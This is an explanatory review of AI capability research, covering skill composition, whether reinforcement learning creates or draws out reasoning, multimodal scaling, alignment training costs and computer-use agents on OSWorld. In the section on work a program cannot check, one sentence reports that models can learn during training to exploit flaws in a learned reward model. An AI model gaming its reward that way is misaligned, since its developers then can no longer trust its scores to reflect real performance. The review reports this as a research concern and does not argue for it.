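Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, even though they had different training data. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. It fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed threshold. They suspect the correlation fell because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being any good at the task.

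In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task came no earlier than its parts. This supports the importance of composition less than it seems to, because the product model makes it nearly inevitable. If a task needs two independent skills and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time, it succeeds at the whole task 64% of the time, so the whole task cannot pass an 80% threshold first. The other 22 cases are harder to explain. In 19 of them the composite came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. Those three all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences and the composite ones used single words, so the simple version may not have tested quite the same skill.

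Liu and colleagues came closer to testing unpredictability by trying to forecast a composite task's whole learning curve without using any of its scores. They compared the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on other tasks, and assumed that similar tasks would have similar curves. The forecasts missed by about 11 percentage points on average when the other tasks included composites, and by 24 points when they included only simple tasks. Simple skills therefore helped somewhat in predicting the combined ones, but much less than other combinations did, so composite tasks seem to have something in common that their parts lack. The forecasts left out most combinations that involved spelling a word backwards, because the models hardly ever got those right throughout training.

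### Composition as a skill of its own

One thing a model may lack is the ability to combine skills it already has. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports an early experiment in which small networks learned to apply five functions in a row, writing out each step. Networks trained on 30 to 100 sequences of functions could carry out 3,125 new ones almost perfectly. A network trained only on the single functions could not combine them reliably.

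Reinforcement learning (RL) may supply this ability. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea as part of the dispute over whether RL gives models new abilities or draws out old ones. The task used 24 functions that change a string of characters in fixed ways (*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, 2026). If one function repeated a string and another reversed it, applying both to "abc" would give "cbacba". Because the functions were artificial, the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in pretraining. The researchers prepared RL problems that used one function, others that used two, and a test that used eight. They conclude that the models acquired new skills by composing ones they already had.

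*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with this. Its models learned to solve single algebra problems and then received RL on chains of three to five. RL greatly improved their performance on these chains if their earlier training had included some two-problem chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the models had all the separate skills. A possible reason is that RL can strengthen only behavior that sometimes succeeds. A model that never completes a three-problem chain gets no reward to learn from, but one already trained on two-problem chains may succeed by luck often enough to start learning.

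A model with a suitable starting point can gain a lot from training on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on pairs of problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but that practising single skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

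The clearest failures to combine skills come from mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after RL. The product model would then predict a score of at least 48% on problems that need both skills, but the models mostly failed them. Models did better in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where they wrote programs to simulate moving objects and could combine kinds of motion they had practised separately. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that a programmer can often merge two working pieces of code, while a mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning to connect the skills. However, the programming models also scored close to zero when the test required a qualitatively different kind of motion.

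The arrangement of the steps matters as well as their number. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models mastered solutions that split the work evenly between two shallow parts before those that required one long chain. Among solutions of the same depth, some shapes remained unreliable throughout. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps wouldn't predict these differences, because the product is the same however the steps fit together.

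## Did reasoning training create new abilities or draw out old ones?

Epoch AI linked the recent speed-up to reasoning models, but researchers disagree about what reasoning training does. Some think it teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, and the experiment with composed string functions suggests that it can. Others think it only makes models reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

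### Attempts, checks and rewards

The training uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its reasoning, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

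advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, which makes it more likely in future, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems on which it most needs to improve.

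The reward depends only on the answer, so training favours whatever reasoning tends to lead to correct answers. That reasoning is often long, and longer reasoning takes more compute, so developers may penalise length. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model that first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems in far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

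OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was among the first models trained this way on a large scale, and it achieved the best results of its time. DeepSeek-R1 was the first model with public weights to match it, according to the history in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

### The pass@k test

To find out whether RL widens the range of problems a model can solve, researchers give the model *k* attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

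pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, pass@*k* also counts problems the model solves only occasionally. The table gives invented figures for four problems.

| Problem | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@256 before RL | Pass@256 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 2% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
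| Average | 11% | 39% | 73% | 50% |

RL has more than tripled this model's accuracy, but the model doesn't solve any problem it couldn't solve before. It also no longer solves problem C, which could happen if training strengthened a method that works on A and B and weakened one that occasionally worked on C.

The test can't distinguish a problem the model can never solve from one it solves extremely rarely. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the 64% falls to 0.1%.

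### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues applied this test to models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems. Its pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 similar problems it had not trained on, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

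They also listed which of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, each model could solve. The base model solved 23, including all 19 that the RL model solved.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the base model's successful attempts at the hardest remaining problems and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, gave similar results.

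The researchers also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. Distillation raised pass@*k* at every number of attempts, so the test can detect when training widens a model's range of abilities.

To find where gains in pass@1 come from, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published RL models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. Some of the gain came from finishing within the token limit, and some from being right more often after finishing. Problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, 3.5% held up as real gains when Yang resampled or read the answers.

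When the token limit was tight, RL changed scores mostly by changing how often models finished their answers. On one group of problems where RL had helped under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the RL models 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. Some of an apparent gain in reasoning can therefore come from learning when to stop.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the strongest position on this side, arguing that RL mainly changes which token the model chooses at a few points where it is uncertain, and only among tokens that the base model already favoured. A cheaper method without RL, which used the model's own attempts to train it at those points, matched or beat RL on mathematics tests.

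### Problems the base model never solved

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 project that continued RL for much longer than usual. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites ProRL's claim that the trained model could solve some problems the base model had failed on despite extensive sampling. Yang's comparison included a later version, ProRL v2. At the token limit used in its training, its entire gain on physics came from finishing more answers within the limit. This weakens the case that longer RL lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before, but it doesn't refute the original claim, because Yang tested a different version on different problems and gave each model only eight attempts.

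*RL Grokking Recipe* started from programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. Ordinary RL failed, so the researchers first gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed. Once it occasionally passed every test, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model's pass@*k* rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

To study how a model gets past such a barrier, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network on an invented language of symbols. The network first learned rules for replacing one string with another. RL then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a particular symbol. Before RL, the network solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

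The network had learned shortcuts. For example, if the rules turned "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" straight into "a". The researchers could check every step, so they knew the shortcuts were valid and not among the basic rules. They repeated the main result on logic circuits with the language model Qwen3-4B. Some of its shortcuts also worked on a type of problem for which it had never needed them in training.

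In the invented language, though, the hardest problems were those where applying the basic rules one at a time would exceed a limit of 256 tokens. With a higher limit, the original network might have solved some of them that way, and Yang would then have counted the gain as finishing, but the shortcuts were still new procedures.

Cai and colleagues got past the barrier with help from a stronger model. Ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they instead added the stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve, and then applied RL. Afterward, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. RL seems to have made new methods reliable here, but the methods probably came from the stronger model.

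### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL raised pass@128 only if pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Competition mathematics is common in pretraining data, while invented languages and puzzles are not. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) and *Select and Improve* both found that even a model that can do every step may need some training on combined steps before RL helps.

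The same training can expand the range of problems a model can solve on one task and shrink it on another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Its pass@1,024 fell on most mathematics tests but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved.

They also compared the methods the model used before and after RL. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 after RL used a binary search. Some of these methods were probably rare in the base model rather than new. A method that the base model used 5% of the time would have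 a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

A higher pass@1,024 does not prove that RL created an ability, either. If RL raised the chance of success from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, pass@1,024 would rise from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can let a model solve more problems in a fixed number of attempts just by making existing methods more or less common. So pass@*k* alone cannot settle whether an ability is new. The stronger evidence for creation comes from experiments like those of Abdulsalam and colleagues, in which the researchers knew what the model had learned in pretraining and could check each step.

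Even in these experiments, RL can both draw out old abilities and create new ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to a billion parameters to play chess. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved in the larger models.

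### Larger models and longer tasks

The finding that RL mostly improves reliability in mathematics holds for many models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The clearest demonstrations that RL can teach new procedures come from much smaller models and artificial tasks. Neither result is direct evidence of what happened inside o1 or its successors, which had far more training.

Meta reports that as Muse Spark received more RL, its pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose steadily, and it also improved on tasks it had not trained on. This counts against an immediate trade-off between reliability and variety. But 16 attempts are too few to rule out the pattern Yue and colleagues found, since their base models often needed many more to catch up with the RL-trained versions. None of the studies here compares a leading company's model with its own base model over hundreds of attempts.

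There is better evidence from some practical tasks outside mathematics that reinforcement learning (RL) lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. *AuXSpec* (2026) used RL to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write precise specifications for computer programs. Within 256 attempts, the RL model solved 33 problems that its starting model could not, and failed only one that the starting model could solve. The starting model had already trained on examples of the task, so its failures were not simply due to unfamiliarity with the format.

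Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might teach more if models could act repeatedly and learn from the results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this for models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a modest gain. An RL agent solved 251 of 300 problems within 64 attempts, compared with 243 for its base model, and the two tied on pure mathematics.

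*KARL* (2026) tested a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which researchers trained to search through documents and answer questions. After three rounds of RL, the better of the trained model's two attempts scored higher than the best of the base model's 16. On another task, 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed 16 times became at least partly solvable, though the researchers had left those questions out of training. Some of them would probably have been solved in another 16 attempts without training, because a model with a 5% chance of success can easily fail 16 times and then succeed at least once in the next 16. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole result, since hardly any questions went from at least partly solvable to unsolved.

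### Work that a program cannot check

The speed-up that Epoch AI found was mainly in mathematics and programming. If RL had made models better at reasoning in general, progress on other tasks should have sped up too. For open-ended tasks, developers often use a second model, trained on people's preferences, to score the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that this score is only an approximation, and that models can learn to exploit its flaws during training.

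Improvements do carry over to some other subjects. In Yang's comparison, 16 of the 20 RL models started from models that already finished nearly all their physics answers. After training mainly on mathematics, all 16 were more accurate at physics, by about three percentage points on average. But physics problems have definite answers, as mathematics problems do. Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found less consistent results. The same mathematics training changed their Qwen and Gemma models' scores in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

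RL can also help models recall facts, which involves little reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), RL models answered factual questions much better than models without RL when given up to 64 attempts, but the gap had narrowed by 256 attempts. The researchers conclude that RL mainly made it easier for models to retrieve facts they already had.

*KARL* is the best evidence here of gains on open-ended work. RL on a single search task raised the model's score on a different one from 45.9 to 50.8, and many of its tests had no short answer for a program to match. These results make it hard to argue that RL helps only with mathematics and code, but they don't show that performance improved as fast on work that is harder to check.

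### From one success in a thousand to dependable success

Suppose RL takes a model from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to solving it 95% of the time. This counts as a new capability category under the simplest of the four tests from the first section, because the model goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding reliably.

Whether the improvement crosses a practical threshold depends on whether someone can check the answers. If the old model was right once in a thousand attempts on average, a user with an automatic check could have made about 3,000 attempts and had a 95% chance of finding a correct answer. Without a check, a correct answer would have been useless because the user couldn't have told which one it was.

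Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. If a task needs ten such successes in a row, with no check between them, the old model would complete it once in 10³⁰ attempts and the new model 60% of the time. RL could make long tasks feasible without teaching the model any new step. This may be one reason agents show wider gains than models answering single mathematics questions.

The test of new internal representations is harder to pass. If RL only makes the model choose a familiar method more often, the network may need no new representations. Yang found that nine of ten seemingly new reasoning steps in a random sample of the RL models' work also appeared in the starting models' attempts. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in RL and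 clear by the end. The shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' network are also good candidates for new representations, since each compresses several steps into one and the network reused them on later problems. RL can probably create new representations, but a rise in reliability alone does not show that it has.

The change is also fairly predictable from the right measurements. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, pretraining loss almost perfectly predicted how models would rank after a large amount of RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models with a higher pass@*k* before RL generally had a higher one afterwards. But someone who tested the old model only 100 times on the problem would have had a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and might reasonably have concluded that the later ability was entirely new.

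## What do multimodal input and alignment training add?

As reasoning improved, developers also trained language models to take images and sound as input, and used alignment training to get them to do what people ask without causing harm. Researchers have measured the effect of each improvement fairly well, at least in smaller models, but it is harder to say what the improvements add to each other. Models that operate a computer by looking at its screen are a good case to study because they need all of these improvements.

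### How pictures get into a language model

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers and computes with those lists. It can also process a picture that has been turned into lists of the same length. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues resized each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 square patches. A single layer of weights converted each patch into a list of numbers, and the network then processed patches and words together, an approach called early fusion. In late fusion, a separate network already trained to interpret pictures processes them first and passes its results to the language model. According to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), most models that handle both text and images use late fusion. It lets developers reuse two networks they have already trained.

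In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) compressed each picture into 1,024 symbols from a fixed set of 8,192, so that a model could generate pictures one symbol at a time, as it does text. They did something similar for speech.

### Do pictures, sound and text help each other?

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained more than 250 models to find out whether one model that learns two kinds of data does better than two separate models. For equal amounts of each kind, they fitted

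joint loss = average of the two separate losses − *C* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the total number of tokens. *C* is the maximum possible benefit from training on the two kinds of data together. The last two terms measure how much the two kinds compete for the model's capacity and training, and both shrink as the model and its data grow. The joint model is worse than the separate ones until the sum of these two terms falls below *C*, and better after that.

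For speech and text, the formula put the crossover at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a slightly larger joint model, which beat the separate models. This is a qualitative change in one sense, because joint training goes from hurting to helping however the loss is rescaled. But the joint model's disadvantage shrinks smoothly to zero before becoming an advantage, and the researchers predicted the crossover from smaller models.

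Adding images doesn't seem to change the overall trend either. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on mixtures of text and images and found that ten times as much computing power lowered the loss by about 11%, almost exactly what OpenAI found for text-only GPT-3. Models that processed text and images together from the start (early fusion) improved at nearly the same rate as models that first processed images separately (late fusion).

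These are averages, and a newer study suggests that they hide opposite effects. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained 268 models on text, images and audio, and expressed the interference in tokens:

effective text tokens = text tokens × e^(−0.558 × share of the data that is pictures)

When 100 billion tokens of pictures are added to a trillion tokens of text, the model learns from the text as if about 50 billion text tokens were missing. Text also seemed to interfere with learning about pictures. But when Khandelwal and colleagues separated understanding pictures from drawing them, they found that text helped with understanding and hindered drawing. Whether the two kinds of data help each other therefore depends on the task.

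In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) got a partly different result. When they added video without captions to a fixed amount of text, the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary web text, but adding captioned pictures made it worse. They suspect the harm came from the captions, which are written differently from ordinary text, rather than from the pictures. Khandelwal and colleagues' image data also consisted of captioned pictures, so captions may explain some of the interference they found.

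*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that extra text improved both understanding and drawing. Its models drew by gradually removing noise from an image. Khandelwal and colleagues, whose models instead predicted image symbols in order, warn that their numbers probably depend on such choices.

### A threshold for information that neither source carries

The strongest evidence that two kinds of input can produce an ability abruptly comes from a much simpler task. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. For one part of the answer, the network had to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum, which can only be guessed if just one of the two digits is known.

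Unmatched pictures and recordings never improved the networks' performance on the sum, however many the researchers added. Matched pairs improved it only after the training data contained about 2,900 different pairs and the network had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. Until then, the loss on the sum stayed at the level of guessing, while the loss on the parts of the answer that needed only one source fell from the start. The researchers measured the loss itself, so pass/fail scoring can't explain the difference.

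The order of the data also mattered. When all the pairs came first, the network learned to add the digits, then lost that ability as it trained on unmatched examples.

Ma and Narayanan saw a similar threshold in a larger, pretrained model that judged whether statements about two photographs were true. Half of the training runs needed more than about 2,550 pairs to do better than guessing, and some never did. The outcome depended partly on the random seed, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments.

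These models had at most 210 million parameters and learned from labelled answers. Shukor and colleagues' training data alone included about three billion captioned pictures, so leading models presumably passed the threshold for simple combinations long ago. There could still be later thresholds for combinations that are rare in their training data.

### Intelligent editing and untrained visual tasks

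*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) claims that some abilities appeared late in the training of a larger model, BAGEL. This open model has 14 billion parameters and can both interpret and generate images. Its developers tested saved copies from different points in training and noted when each ability reached 85% of its best score.

| Ability | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
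| Answering questions about pictures | 0.18 trillion |
| Drawing from a description | 0.68 trillion |
| Ordinary edits to a picture | 2.64 trillion |
| "Intelligent" edits | 3.61 trillion |

Intelligent edits, such as showing a closed cabinet with its drawers open, require some understanding of the scene. BAGEL's score on these edits rose from 15 to 45 out of 100 late in training. Before that, it usually returned the picture almost unchanged. Another open model that often did the same scored 14.9, so a score of 15 may reflect hardly any ability.

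This is the order we would expect from the product model, since editing needs both understanding and drawing. The late rise is harder to interpret. Shortly before it, the developers raised the picture resolution and increased the share of data that interleaves pictures with text from 25% to 45%, specifically to encourage reasoning across the two. One training run can't show whether the rise came from these changes or from longer training.

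Two smaller comparisons are more informative. When the developers removed the input that carries most of a picture's meaning, the score for intelligent edits fell by 16%, while the score for ordinary edits barely fell. When they let the full model write out a plan before editing, its score for intelligent edits rose from 45 to 55. Both the visual input and the plan help, but the developers did not report results for a plan without that input, so it is unclear whether the two interact.

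Researchers have also claimed new abilities for video generators. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's Veo 3 on 62 kinds of task for which it had no specific training. They gave it a picture as the first frame and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one. On small mazes, Veo 3 found a valid route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which was announced about five months earlier.

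If all the mazes were equally hard, those figures would mean that Veo 2 solved a maze on 1.5% of single attempts and Veo 3 on 14%. That is a large improvement, but Veo 3 would still fail six times out of seven. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, which is a much weaker standard than requiring it to go from almost never succeeding to succeeding reliably. Veo 3 also did worse than chance on puzzles that required rotating or reflecting a shape, and on one symmetry task the best wording of the instruction beat the worst by 64 percentage points. An image generator did at least as well on rectangular mazes, so video wasn't essential for those simpler ones, but the image generator failed every irregular maze.

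Later work makes the broader claim more convincing. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes a model that answers visual tasks with images and matched or beat specialist systems at outlining objects and estimating distances. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) reports similar results for a system built on a video generator. Learning to generate images or video therefore seems to teach a model a good deal about interpreting them. But in the second case, at least, the researchers had converted the generator into a new model for these tasks, so the result doesn't show that an existing generator could already do them.

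The evidence on reasoning with video is mixed. In *Thinking in Frames*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that generating a longer video helped a model solve more complicated mazes, much as longer written reasoning helps language models. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) reports that video models often produce sequences that look logical but fail a strict check.

### Following instructions and avoiding harm

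OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic example of training a model to follow instructions. In 2022, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on answers people had written and on people's rankings of the model's outputs. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The original had only learned to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions. The smaller model had almost certainly learned fewer facts, but it was much more likely to respond with an answer.

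This result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and later training mostly teaches it how to present this knowledge. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this measurable by considering how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task, if the program can use the model. Good performance at mathematics, translation or following instructions could require megabytes or even gigabytes with a model that had only been pretrained, but after post-training less than a kilobyte was enough, about as much text as a long paragraph.

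That supports the hypothesis, because the pretrained model already made the performance possible. But it also shows why "superficial" is misleading. An ordinary user can't type a gigabyte of instructions, so for them post-training determines whether the model can do the task. Reliability also matters, because occasional lapses compound over a long list of instructions. With a more dependable model, people can delegate work they would otherwise have to check line by line. By the tests in the first section, alignment training can therefore move an ability past a practical threshold without giving the model any new knowledge.

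There is also some evidence that post-training changes more than how models present their answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined models at several stages of training and altered their internal activity to see what affected their judgements. Post-training largely preserved how the models represented a text, but it changed how they used that information to answer questions, in early layers of the network as well as the last ones. The change was not always an improvement, since in some models less of the relevant information reached the point where the model answered.

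### When alignment training costs capability

Researchers have worried since at least 2021 that alignment training makes models less capable, a loss they call the alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback has made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

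Training a model to avoid harm can weaken its abilities, especially if it is a reasoning model. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that reasoning training made a model less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored its safety but lowered its reasoning scores on three benchmarks. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests outright restored more safety than teaching it to reason about them first, but it also lowered accuracy more.

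The loss of capability from alignment training varies a lot between models and tasks. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) strengthened the alignment of two models with a method that rewarded honesty and helpfulness as well as harmlessness. On school mathematics problems, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 82% to 66%, while Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell only from 57% to 55%. Both models improved on a test of truthfulness.

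Developers can probably avoid much of this tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, including using safety examples with shorter reasoning and leaving the weights that matter most for reasoning unchanged. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses moderately difficult safety problems, with rewards that a program can check, to make a model safer without lowering its general ability. If methods like these work on leading models, the tax comes mostly from particular training methods rather than from safety training in general.

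### Converting an improvement into computing power

A developer who wants to compare alignment training with a larger pretraining run needs a common unit. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power *C* gets a better score after some improvement. The researcher estimates *C*′, the computing power that would have been needed to reach the same score without the improvement. Then

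compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*

When an improved small model outperforms an unimproved large one, the ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on how much extra compute the improvement is worth. Raters preferred the version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI had trained the different sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the largest took roughly 175 ÷ 1.3, or 135, times as much compute as the 1.3-billion-parameter version. Instruction training was therefore worth at least a 135-fold increase in training compute, as measured by raters' preferences. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, such as better prompts and tool use, were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase.

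The figure applies only to the test in question. A gain of 135 on raters' preferences doesn't show whether the model got better at chemistry, and the Qwen model's gain on school mathematics would be less than one. The unit also stops being useful for some additions. No amount of extra text training would let a model without visual input describe a photograph it has never received, so the gain from adding visual input is infinite for that task. An infinite gain is a reasonable sign that a new input has made a new kind of task possible, although it doesn't show that the model does the task in a new way.

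More recent estimates often use other units. Khandelwal and colleagues convert the effect of pictures into an equivalent number of text tokens. Ivanov measures progress in points on the ECI, and finds that just over half of open models' recent progress came from something other than better pretraining. Neither estimate isolates the effect of alignment training, and reasoning training probably accounts for much of the progress Ivanov attributes to other sources than pretraining.

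### Operating a computer from its screen

To operate a computer, a model receives a goal and a screenshot and responds with an action, such as clicking a point or typing text. A program carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished. The model has to locate things on the screen, plan a series of steps and stick to what the user asked for.

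*OSWorld* (2024) introduced 369 tasks of this kind in real applications. Scripts check the resulting files and settings (*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2026), so an agent gets no credit for claiming success. People completed about 72% of the tasks.

| Date | Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent in the original study | 12% |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% |
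| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |

The comparison is rough because the last two scores are for OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, and the companies allowed their agents different numbers of steps. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that the reported scores of several models are now above the human level.

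Of the five scores, only that of OpenAI's agent is a candidate for a jump. It came about seven months earlier than the previous six months' rate of progress would predict when measured in percentage points, and about four months earlier in log-odds. Afterwards, progress stayed faster than before in percentage points but returned to roughly its old pace in log-odds, so whether the jump also came with a change in slope depends on the scale.

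In 2024, vision was clearly a weakness for agents. The best agent in the original study used only a text description of the screen, like the ones that computers provide for blind users. A similar agent did no better when it was also given screenshots, and agents that had only screenshots completed about 5% of the tasks. OpenAI described its 2025 agent as a combination of GPT-4o's vision, then eight months old, and reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that planning improved more than vision between October 2024 and January 2025, although OpenAI had also trained the agent to use screens.

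That last detail suggests that training on similar tasks could instead explain the whole rise. Developers now train models directly on operating computers, often with large numbers of automatically generated exercises. In *Odysseys* (2026), leading models with this kind of training got the best results on long web tasks. A high score might therefore reflect training on similar tasks rather than general abilities to see, reason and follow instructions combining into something new.

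Practice seems to explain most of some smaller models' scores on OSWorld. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on a wider range of software. One model with 8 billion parameters had a reported OSWorld score of 52% but completed only 6% of the new tasks, and another fell from 46% to 11%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 68% of the new tasks, so its ability was much more general.

Agents show a different weakness on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent has to complete an expense claim by following a written guide, finding the right amount among messy receipts, noticing an email that arrives halfway through and asking the user about an inconsistency. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

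The tasks have about 27 checkpoints each. If Opus 4.8 passed each checkpoint independently 55% of the time, it would almost never complete a whole task. Its failures must therefore cluster, with some tasks entirely right and others mostly wrong. The agents failed because they forgot conditions the user had set, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work, and only rarely because they couldn't work the controls.

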